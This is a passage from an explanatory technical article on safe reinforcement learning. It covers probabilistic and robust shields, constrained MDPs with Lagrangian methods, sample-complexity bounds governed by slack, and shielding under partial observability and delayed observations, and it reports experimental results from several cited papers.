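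Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof gives no general way to compute one. They approach it step by step, using a log of what the agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
3. Compute the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed this choice as well.
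4. Allow the choice if that risk is within the limit. Otherwise, leave the shield as it was.
5. Repeat with the next choice.

Every intermediate shield is safe. The order of the log matters because a useless risk early on can use up risk allowance that a useful one needs later. A builder should therefore put the most valuable choices first.

An online version starts without a log and extends the shield after each episode, or full run of the task. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it in later episodes. Updating the shield during an episode would be a mistake, because it would then allow the risk in whichever room the agent entered, left or right, since it had allowed none in the other. The total risk would again be 100%, even though each version of the shield was safe.

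### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. They used three kinds of agent and three limits for each model. The table shows results for the agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

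| Shield | Corridor, limit 10% | Small drone grid, limit 20% | Large drone grid, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Absolute | 0%, 2% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Additive threshold | 0%, 2% | 24.0%, about all | 13.9%, 92% |
| Optimistic | 10.1%, 21% | 24.2%, about all | 58.6%, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 2% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Built from a log | 10.0%, 20% | 20.0%, 66% | 20.0%, 74% |
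| Built online | 10.0%, 20% | 16.0%, 54% | 19.7%, 73% |

The pessimistic shield was no more useful than an absolute one. A builder could not have predicted how the additive threshold would behave. It acted like an absolute shield in the corridor, but in the small drone grid it acted like no shield and let the agent exceed the limit. In the large grid it did better than any of the guaranteed shields.

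In most of these cases, the shields built from a log or online used nearly all of their allowed risk, and they allowed far more risk than the other guaranteed shields. Shields built online did almost as well as those built from a log of a million steps. In most of the tests, 40,000 logged steps were enough to come close to the final result.

The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can miss later accidents. One result from the battery model suggests they do. A cautious agent had a 6.3% risk without a shield. With a limit of 20%, the optimistic shield must leave this agent's actions unchanged, so its risk should still be 6.3%, but the reported risk is 0.2%. The measured risks may therefore be too low, though the guarantee for the online shield doesn't depend on these simulations.

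Using the whole history also has a drawback when an agent acts at random. Such an agent rarely repeats a long history, so its log provides little evidence for a shield that approves one history at a time. For this agent in the small drone grid, with a risk limit of 20%, the shield built from a log allowed 72% of choices, the same as the absolute shield. A version that used only the current state allowed 81%, with an accident risk of 2.7%. For the reward-seeking agent in the table, however, that simpler version was often much stricter than the one with memory. In the large grid it allowed only 16% of choices, again no more than the absolute shield.

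The computation was manageable. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second on one processor core at the standard episode length, although the rate fell to about 300 in the small drone grid when episodes lasted 200 steps. No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. The largest model had only 87,000 states, so these figures are weak evidence of how a shield would perform on a model with billions.

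### Storing the remaining allowance in the state

The two-room problem arises because the shield has no information about what the agent would do in the other room. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid it by making the agent decide in advance. They add to the state a number q, the risk the agent is still allowed to take. At the start, q equals the limit.

Whenever the agent acts, it also says how much allowance it will have in each state that might follow. Two conditions apply:

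- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current q.
- The allowance in each next state must be at least the minimal violation probability there, or a slight overestimate of it. For an unsafe state, this is 1.

In the two rooms, the agent starts with q = 50%. Before the coin toss, it can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, because the average is 50%. It can also do the reverse, or assign 50% to each. No ordinary shield could allow both policies, but the agent can now follow either one, as long as it commits to it before it knows which room it will enter.

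In the four-step example, the agent starts with a risk allowance of 10%. If it chooses B, the chance of an accident uses up 6 percentage points, which leaves 4 to spread over the 94% of cases in which nothing goes wrong. Its new allowance is 4/0.94 = 4.3%, which is too little to choose B again for certain. But it could choose B at the second step with a probability of about 71% and A otherwise, which would bring the total risk to 10%.

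Induction on the number of steps left shows that the limit holds. With no steps left, the chance of an accident is 0 in a state that isn't unsafe, and an unsafe state has an allowance of 1, so the chance never exceeds the allowance q. Suppose this holds with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, the chance of an accident is the average of the chances in the next states. Each of those chances is at most that state's allowance, and the allowances average at most q, so the chance never exceeds q for any number of steps.

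The agent always has a permitted action if the estimates of the minimal violation probability are never too low and, in every state, some action keeps the average estimate from rising. On the ledge with a 1% risk per step, an estimate of 9.6% does not meet these conditions, and an agent that arrived there with an allowance of 9.6% would have no permitted action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the minimal probabilities are exact, the best policy with the allowance earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. If the probabilities are close estimates, it earns nearly as much, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

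They tested the method in six small environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. In a grid where lava separated the agent from its goal, ordinary PPO quickly learned to go straight across the lava. With the allowance and a limit of 1%, learning took much longer because the agent had to find the bridge. The method still worked in a simplified Pac-Man with one ghost, where the safety model had over 100,000 states.

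Two standard algorithms that limit an average cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the safety constraint, but neither optimised reward in every environment. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the others had to learn from experience. Training also lasted at most 500,000 steps, and the researchers suggest that the other algorithms may converge slowly under strict limits.

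A builder training a new agent can use the allowance from the start. Adding it to a finished agent is harder because the agent has no output for dividing up its risk, so a shield built from the agent's logs is more practical.

Both methods depend more heavily on the model than an absolute shield does, because they require the probabilities of outcomes as well as which outcomes are possible. If action B causes an accident 12% of the time instead of the modeled 6%, a single use exceeds the 10% limit, and neither the log nor the allowance will prevent it.

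## Learning when the dynamics are unknown

A shield that limits risk needs accurate probabilities, which are often unavailable. The agent then has to learn from experience, and how much it must know beforehand depends on the safety requirement. It needs little prior knowledge to end up with a policy whose average cost stays within a budget, but much more to avoid every accident while learning.

### A budget on average cost

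In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a budget b. If entering an unsafe state costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost equals the probability of an accident, so a limit on total risk is a special case. In general, a budget restricts only the average cost over runs. A robot that hits nothing in nine runs and ten shelves in the tenth averages one collision per run, so it meets a budget of one.

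The slack ζ is the amount by which the safest policy undercuts the budget:

ζ = b − the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two routes. The short one earns a reward of 10 and causes 5 bumps per run on average, while the long one earns 6 and causes 1. If the budget is an average of 3 bumps per run, the long route leaves a slack of 2. The best policy takes each route in half its runs, which earns 8 on average and uses the whole budget.

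The Lagrangian method finds this policy by putting a price λ on cost. It repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy that maximises reward − λ × cost. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.
2. Change the price to λ + η(C − b), where C is the expected cost of that policy and η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set the price to zero.

The Lagrange multiplier therefore rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. With η = 0.15 and a multiplier starting at zero, the robot first takes the short route, and the multiplier rises by 0.3 each time. When it reaches 1.2, the long route becomes better, because its return after the penalty is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, compared with 10 − 6 = 4 for the short route. The multiplier then drops to 0.9, which makes the short route better again, and the robot alternates between the two routes from then on.

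The solution is the average of these policies, so the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) returns a mixture of all the policies it went through. If a builder keeps only the last policy, the robot will either always take the short route and break the budget, or always take the long route. Even with the mixture, half the runs cause 5 bumps on average.

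*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes Lagrangian methods as often effective in practice but unable to guarantee safety at any given time. This description is fair because the Lagrange multiplier increases only after the agent has exceeded the safety limit.

### When no policy meets the budget

If the budget is 0.5 bumps, the slack is −0.5. The robot soon takes the long route every time, which is the safest it can do, but it still exceeds the budget by 0.5 bumps per run. The penalty per bump therefore keeps rising, and reward counts for less and less. In a richer environment, the agent would eventually give up most of its task for a tiny gain in safety. If the algorithm caps the penalty, it stays at the cap and the final policy still exceeds the budget.

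A builder can work out how high the price should go. When slack is positive, the right price is at most

(reward of the best policy within budget − reward of the safest policy) / ζ.

For the first budget, the bound is (8 − 6)/2 = 1, which is the Lagrange multiplier around which the robot alternated. If the multiplier climbs far above this bound, the slack is smaller than the builder thought, no policy meets the budget, or the learner has not found one that does.

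It is better to estimate the slack, the gap between the cost budget and the lowest achievable cost, before training an agent on the task. The builder can first train an agent to minimise cost alone and compare the result with the budget. Vaswani and colleagues show how to use a simulator to estimate the slack to within a factor of two, although this takes more data when the slack is small.

### How slack determines the amount of data

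Slack also determines how much data a learner needs. Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They ask how many samples it takes to find, with high probability, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible. For S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, the answers are roughly

- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, and
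- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples if it may not exceed the budget at all.

The first figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The second is larger by a factor of (L/ζ)², where L = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total cost possible when each step costs at most 1.

| Slack, as a share of the largest possible cost | Data needed for zero violation, relative to allowing a small one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
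| 10% | 100 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times |

These ratios leave out constants and logarithms, and they apply to the hardest problems of a given size, so a particular robot may need far less data. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on all problems.

Another pair of routes shows where the square comes from. The budget is again 3. The short route earns 10 and costs exactly 3, and a detour earns nothing and costs 1, so the slack is 2. If the robot wrongly estimates the cost of the short route as 3.1, it has to take the detour in about 5% of its runs, and its reward falls to 9.5. If the detour instead costs 2.9, the slack is 0.1, and the same error makes the robot take the detour in half its runs, so its reward falls to 5. To lose only half a point, it would need an estimate about 20 times as accurate. Estimation error is inversely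 proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so that takes about 400 times as much data.

This makes slack the most direct measure of how easy a constraint is. A rule can be short and simple to model but still hard to learn if even the safest policy barely satisfies it. For example, a budget equal to the most careful human driver's record might leave no slack.

The result also holds without a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that learns only by acting, in episodes of H steps. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. The second number is larger by a factor of (H/ζ)², the same ratio as before with H as the largest possible cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same 1/ζ² factor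 in its upper bound for agents that run indefinitely.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack for several budgets by taking each policy's smallest margin across the budgets, then choosing the policy for which that margin is largest. Two budgets that each leave plenty of slack on their own can therefore leave none together, just as the car could not avoid both the wall and the lorry behind it.

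"Zero violation" in these results means that the finished policy keeps its expected cost within the budget, though the agent may exceed it while learning. Liu and colleagues' agent is designed to underestimate the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so that it will try them. Their bound on violations during learning also lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones.

### Why data alone cannot establish "always safe"

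A budget of zero leaves no slack because costs cannot be negative. As the slack approaches zero, the amount of data given by the formula grows without limit. For the rule "always safe", this difficulty is real rather than a weakness of the formula.

Suppose a robot must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever. One room is perfectly safe. In the other, a fault destroys the robot with probability p each second, and the robot has no information about which room is which. If p is one in a billion and the robot first spends a million seconds in each room, there is a 99.9% chance that no fault occurs, in which case the robot has to guess. Whatever rule it uses, it will be wrong about half the time or more in at least one arrangement of the rooms.

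Over unlimited time, the robot is certain to survive in one room and certain not to in the other, so its survival depends on that guess. A longer trial does not solve the problem, because however long the trial is, p could be too small to detect. Therefore, without more information about the environment, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for "always safe" after a number of steps fixed in advance.

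Liveness properties have the same problem, so safety has no advantage over the task here. If we change the rare event in the example from being destroyed to reaching the target, the example shows that "eventually reach the target" cannot be learned with such a guarantee either. If the event is a visit to a charger, the same is true of "return to the charger again and again".

The difficulty disappears if the safety rule has a deadline. For the rule "no accident in the next 1,000 seconds", the wrong room adds a risk of only one in a million, so a robot that guesses wrong is still almost as safe as possible. Prior knowledge can also help. If the builder knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, a few hundred uneventful seconds in a room are strong evidence that the room has no fault. If the builder has a list of all possible transitions, the builder can see from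 the list which room contains the fault.

### Starting from a safe region

Avoiding every accident during learning requires still more knowledge, because each action must be safe even the first time the agent tries it. If one of two actions is fatal and the agent has no information about either, it may pick the fatal one, however good its algorithm is, so every method must make some assumptions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) compares the assumptions of several approaches, and the table gives a simplified version of that comparison.

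| Approach | What the builder must supply | What happens during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or reset | A recovery policy, a way to reset the machine, or a learned model of recovery | The agent switches to recovery when the risk is high. |
| Constrained policy updates | The costs, and a way to update the policy that keeps it roughly within budget | The updates limit cost, usually on average. |
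| Growing a safe region | An initial safe region and assumptions about uncertainty or smoothness | The agent stays in the region while it collects data. |
| Shield from a given model | The part of the model that matters for safety | The shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. |

A car with untested brakes illustrates how a safe region grows. The car has 20 m of clear track, and its engineers are sure of only 1 m/s² of braking. That is enough to stop from 6.3 m/s, so they keep the first tests at or below 6 m/s. These tests show that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² at those speeds.

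To go faster, the engineers need an assumption about speeds they haven't tested. If braking weakens by at most 0.2 m/s² for each extra metre per second, the car can certainly stop from 10.9 m/s, so the engineers can extend the tests to that speed. Each round of measurements supports the next extension.

The extension is reliable only if the smoothness assumption holds. If the brakes suddenly fade at 8 m/s, the car may crash on its first run above that speed. The method can also miss safe states. If two safe regions have an uncertain one between them, the agent has to stay in the region where it started, even if it could have crossed safely.

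Some earlier methods modelled the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, which give a margin of error for each prediction. *Robust Shielding* points out that the guarantees of one such method depend on the prior assumptions of the Gaussian process and on a known Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that a good controller steadily reduces, much as friction reduces the energy of a pendulum, and it is hard to construct in practice.

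### A shield built from intervals

A builder can collect data first and then build a shield that allows for errors in the data, instead of growing a region. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this in five steps.

The builder first collects samples by running every action in every state of a simulator many times and counting how often each next state follows. The simulator needs to cover only the part of the environment that matters for safety.

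**Step 2 turns the counts into intervals.** For each transition, the standard Clopper-Pearson formula gives a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The permitted chance of error is divided among all the transitions, so for 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.005%.

The intervals are wide at first. The table shows the upper limit for an action that has never caused a crash, under those settings.

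| Trials without a crash | Highest crash probability in the interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% |

The third step is to compute the worst-case risk. The program treats the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose a drone's move has a 1–4% chance of causing a crash, a 5–15% chance of leading to a cell with a 50% risk, and an 80–95% chance of leading to a safe cell. The adversary picks 4%, 15% and 81%, so the risk of the move is 4% + 7.5% = 11.5%. If the program used the best estimates of 2%, 10% and 88% instead, the risk would be 7%. With a limit of 10%, a shield that relied on those estimates would accept the move, even though its true risk might exceed the limit.

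The fourth step is to check the starting state's worst-case risk. If that risk exceeds the limit, the shield cannot guarantee staying within it, and the builder needs more samples or a higher limit.

In step 5, the agent divides up its risk allowance as it does when the probabilities are known, except that the average of the next allowances must not exceed the current one even for the worst probabilities in the intervals.

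If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield respects the limit, during training and afterwards. If the worst-case risks are exact and the safety model omits nothing, the shield allows every policy that would be safe for all the probabilities in the intervals.

The confidence level and the risk limit are separate numbers, and a builder has to consider both. With 95% confidence and a risk limit of 1%, there may be a 5% chance that the shield is based on wrong intervals and provides no guarantee. Keeping the overall risk to 1% therefore requires much more than 95% confidence.

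Counting also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that the builder knows which transitions exist (the graph of the MDP) or that every transition has at least a known minimum probability. In the second case, the observed transitions must account for enough of the total probability that less than the minimum is left for any unseen transition. With a minimum of 1% and the settings above, an action that always has the same result needs about 1,055 samples. With a minimum of one in a million, like the probability of the drone's motor failure, the same action needs more than ten million.

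The researchers tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using up to 20,000 samples per action. A shield based on single estimates of the probabilities often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold with small or moderate samples. The interval shields met the threshold, and as the data increased, their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals too wide to build a shield.

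Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. These are enough episodes to reveal a shield that often fails, but far too few to confirm that a risk is small, so the case for the interval shield depends on the proof. The proof depends on the simulator. Collecting the samples requires trying dangerous actions repeatedly, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. If the simulator is wrong, more samples only produce narrower intervals around the wrong probabilities.

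### Building the shield from old data

Without a simulator, past data may be enough to build a shield. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build one from a fixed dataset that an earlier policy collected. They assume that the builder knows the graph and which states are unsafe or targets.

Their intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper-Pearson formula but much looser for rare events. For the action with 1,000 crash-free trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 7%, compared with 1.1% from Clopper-Pearson. The researchers say tighter methods may be possible, and a builder with little data should use one.

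The shield allows an action if the worst-case chance of failing to reach a target safely is below a threshold. The threshold applies only to future risk, so it doesn't limit the total risk over a run. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any others whose risk is within a small margin of it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The learner then improves on the earlier policy, but only where it has enough data. For an action that appears in the records at most three or seven times, depending on the benchmark, it copies the earlier policy's choice. Copying would be dangerous if that policy took unsafe actions, so the method first removes those actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

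They tested this on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment. With small data sets, the shielded learners did better on average, and their advantage was larger in the worst 1% of runs. The clearest result came from a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every data set size. With enough data, both kinds of learner did about equally well.

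The thresholds were 1% in Pac-Man but 20% in the three smaller benchmarks, so "safe" was a rather weak requirement in those three. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the learners with little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. A shield with little information should behave this way, but the result shows that poor data can make the task impossible even when staying safe is easy.

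### Updating the shield while the agent learns

An agent with no simulator or existing data has to collect data as it works. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the graph is known. The agent counts transitions while it learns, and every 1,000 episodes a program recomputes the intervals and the shield from these counts.

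A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because when it blocks an action with wide intervals, the agent never tries the action and the intervals stay wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. The agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments without these random steps, but allowing them means the method cannot guarantee safety during learning. Its default intervals also lack a statistical guarantee, because the researchers chose a formula that narrows them faster.

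The shields still prevented many accidents. In most environments, the agent that had to learn the probabilities had about as many accidents as an agent whose shield used the true ones. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, its final policy crashed in 99% of episodes, despite a large penalty for crashing. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it crashed in 4.5%.

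The shield's lookahead distance made a large difference. The next table shows the final policies' results in 100-step episodes near the gravity well and at a crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Accidents, crossroads | Accidents, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
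| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, looking 75 steps ahead gave no more protection than looking 6 steps ahead. Near the gravity well, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but lowered its reward.

The cautious shield did not always keep the agent within the safety limit. In an aircraft-avoidance task with a limit of 5%, the final policy broke the safety rule in about 8% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early on and collected most of its data there. Other routes had wider intervals and looked worse, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar one even if a safer one existed. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the violation rate to 12.9%, while updating it every 2,000 lowered the rate to 7.0%. Near the gravity well the pattern reversed, with no accidents at 250 and 8.2% at 2,000. A builder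 would have to tune the update frequency for each machine, and the tuning itself could cause accidents.

### Sharing data between states

All these methods estimate each transition separately, which is impossible when the state is continuous and the agent never visits the same state twice. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of features of the state and action. The builder supplies the features, but the weights are unknown. Because all states share these weights, data from one state help to estimate the transitions from every other.

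The builder also supplies an initial safe set with safe actions. The method enlarges it in three stages:

1. The agent acts under the current shield and collects data.
2. A program estimates the probability of staying in a candidate set for N steps and subtracts a margin for statistical error. It removes every state where the result is below 1 − ε, then repeats the calculation on the smaller set until nothing more drops out.
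3. The program tests the remaining set on fresh, independent data. The new set replaces the old one only if it passes and contains the whole of the old one.

The test needs fresh data because the search in the second stage favours states that look safe, and some of them look safe only because the agent was lucky there. Reusing the same data would repeat that luck. With fresh data and 95% confidence, a set that fails the definition of safety has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This limit applies to each test separately, so a builder who plans twenty updates should use a much higher confidence level for each.

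For continuous states, the program also has to work on a grid and subtract an allowance for the gaps between grid points. The allowance is the number of features × their rate of change × the grid spacing. With 10 features, a rate of change of 1 and a spacing of 0.001, it is 0.01 at every step. If the accepted risk ε is 1%, the allowance takes up the whole margin, so the program can hardly certify anything. A finer grid solves this but needs many more points.

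Hashimoto and colleagues present the linear model as a compromise and do not claim that real machines are linear. The margins cover errors in the weights but not a missing feature, such as brake temperature.

### When the model is wrong

Statistical margins protect against having too little data, but not against data that describe a different system from the one the agent is running on. Three kinds of error are worth checking separately.

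**A missing transition** is the only modelling error that can break an absolute shield, since such a shield ignores probabilities. If the builder knows the graph, as most of the designs above assume, an absolute shield needs no data. It makes sense to compute that shield first and to learn probabilities only if it is too restrictive.

**The model's probabilities may be slightly off.** If the modelled and real probabilities of each step's outcomes differ by at most d in total, the model and reality diverge with a probability of at most d per step, so over n steps the true risk can exceed the computed risk by up to nd. An error of 0.01 percentage points per step can add 10 percentage points of risk over 1,000 steps. The error per step therefore has to be far smaller than the risk limit, and even smaller for longer missions.

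**The system may change.** Suppose worn tyres raise a robot's chance of skidding from 2% to 10%. If the shield's data contain 10,000 old trials and 100 new ones, the estimate rises only to about 2.1%, with a narrow interval around it. More old data would make the error worse. A builder can reduce the error by discarding old data or giving them less weight, but this widens the intervals and makes the shield stricter. Conditions that the sensors don't record can also make the estimate wrong, because the system then behaves differently at different times in the same recorded state.

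While the agent runs, a program should compare what happens with what the model predicts. It can detect a transition outside the graph the first time it happens, but wrong probabilities take longer to detect. If the model gives the wind a 5% chance of diverting the drone on each move and the true figure is 10%, then after 200 moves the drone will have been diverted about 20 times instead of the predicted 10, which would rarely happen if the model were right. But if the chance of a motor failure rises from one in a million per step to one in a thousand, most flights of 300 steps will show nothing unusual. The first evidence of such a rare and catastrophic failure in the flight data may be a crash, so the builder has to find the change by inspecting the motors.

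## Hidden information and other agents

A correct model shows which actions are safe in each state. An agent can use the model only if it has enough information about its current state and what other agents will do. Without that information, it may be unable to identify a safe action even though one exists.

### Left or right

A robot at the end of a dark passage has to step left or right. One side has a pit, and the robot can't sense which.

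| | Pit on the left | Pit on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Step left | Falls | Safe |
| Step right | Safe | Falls |

Each column contains a safe action, so the backward algorithm puts both states in the safe set. But no action is safe in both states, so for this robot the junction is a dead end.

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. The shield keeps a list, called the belief support, of all the states that fit what the agent has done and observed so far. If the list is B, then after action a and observation z it becomes

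B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0},

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. In other words, the program lists every state that could come next and crosses out those that could not have produced the observation.

The backward algorithm can then run on these lists instead of on single states. It starts by marking every list that contains an unsafe state and proceeds as before. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses that the result does not depend on transition probabilities. Even if the pit is on the left 99% of the time, stepping right is still risky, so an absolute shield blocks it.

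A safe action must be safe in every state on the list, and it must also leave the robot able to act safely afterwards. Walking down the passage towards the junction is safe only if the robot will find out where the pit is before it has to take the next step; otherwise the walk leads into the trap.

### Looking before it is too late

Suppose the passage has a lamp that the robot can stop and switch on to light up the junction. Walking on in the dark leads to the list {pit left, pit right}, which is marked, so the shield blocks that move. Switching on the lamp leads to {pit left} or {pit right}, depending on what the robot sees, and each of these has a safe action. The shield therefore makes the robot look before walking on, without needing an explicit rule to do so.

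This works only while the robot can still stop. If a conveyor belt carries it to the junction, it has to see the lamp early enough to turn. An unreliable lamp is acceptable if the robot can wait and try again, though the wait may be long.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give an example from a task called Evade. An agent with a short field of view has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot might be.

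### What these shields achieved

Carr and colleagues tested such shields on six grid tasks with five deep-learning algorithms. The table gives the number of safety violations for one of the algorithms, REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
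| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The researchers phased out the shield by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent met the consequences of its own unsafe choices a few at a time. This worked much better than switching the shield off suddenly. However, the shield was still partly on for some of the later training, which partly explains the low count of 27. Gradual removal is the better choice for a builder who has to remove a shield, but it still left some violations.

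The shields also helped the agents learn, because an episode that doesn't end in a crash is more likely to reach the goal. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, the same agent reached the exit after about 47 steps. In Evade, the shield made little difference to reward, because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely.

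Hidden information was the main difficulty in these tasks. When the agent could observe the full state, it quickly learned the best policy in every task, even without a shield. Giving it only the belief support, a list of the states it might be in, helped it learn but did not make it safe, because the list doesn't show where an action may lead.

These shields avoid unsafe states and also keep the agent in states from which it can still reach its target. An agent that gives every allowed action a nonzero probability will then reach the target eventually, just as the robot tossing coins eventually got through one of the two aisles, but there is no limit on how long it may take. This stronger guarantee requires the model's transitions to match the real ones exactly. Extra transitions in the model don't endanger a shield that only avoids unsafe states, but here one of them could be a route to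 the target that doesn't really exist.

### The price of keeping a list

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists of states, which is 1,023 for ten states and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Most of them never arise, but Carr and colleagues note that finding a policy that is certain to be safe and reach its target is EXPTIME-complete, meaning every algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest problems. They save time by searching for a large collection of safe lists instead of the complete one, so the shield may block some actions unnecessarily.

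In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (2025), Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and compute a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every relevant shield allows it. The table compares the two methods.

| Task | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for the divided shield |
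|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with hidden traps | 257 | 1 h 45 min | 25 min |
| Larger maze | 401 | Over 27 h, not finished | 27 min |
| Evade | 10,368 | 25 min | 4 min |
| Intercepting another robot | 49,235 | Over 27 h, not finished | 1 h 17 min |

The maze took longer than Evade even though it has far fewer states. In the maze, the agent observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither, so the lists of states it could be in can become very long. A builder should therefore check how many states look alike before considering the total number.

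The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of problem it can handle, but the largest model size it reports is only about five times the largest it solved with a single shield. For one larger task, the program could not finish building the full model. Dividing the model can also bring back the left-or-right problem. If the agent may be in either of two quarters, one shield may allow only left and the other only right. The paper's theorem shows that an action allowed by every shield never leads to an unsafe state, but it doesn't show that such an action always exists. A builder has to check this separately, especially at the borders.

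### Observations that arrive late

A delayed observation also hides the current state. The agent has only the old observation and the commands it has issued since. It could calculate the current state from these if its model were exact and nothing else moved, but it can't when there is a pedestrian, who may have moved in the meantime.

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields for a car in a realistic driving simulator. The simulated pedestrians could move 1 m in any direction every half-second. If observations are 1.5 seconds old, a pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the last observed position, and the car has to brake early enough for every position in that range.

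The game must now include a memory of the commands issued during the delay, so its size can grow exponentially with the delay. The program solves the game without a delay first, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. This reduces the work because a state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the program can discard it immediately. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

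The car never broke the safety rule in these tests, but it occasionally entered states where the shield had no safe action. The researchers attribute this to their model rounding distance and speed to whole steps on a grid. Counting only accidents would miss these states, so the software should also record every time the shield has no safe action.

Delay also lowers performance. In a grid world where a child chased a robot that was collecting treasure, the robot's average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 with no delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, and the number of shield interventions rose from 91 to 122. The same computation gives the longest delay at which each state is still safe, which a builder can compare with the delay of the machine's slowest sensor.

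### Two robots and two exits

Two robots have to leave a room at the same moment. The room has two exits, A and B, and the robots crash if they choose the same one.

| | Robot 2 takes A | Robot 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes A | Crash | Safe |
| Robot 1 takes B | Safe | Crash |

The left-or-right table also applies here, with the other robot's choice in place of the pit. Two of the four combinations are safe, but neither robot has an action that is safe whatever the other does. A lamp would not help, because there is nothing to see until the robots choose. Unlike the robot facing the pit, though, these two can coordinate their choices in advance.

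### Who has to talk to whom

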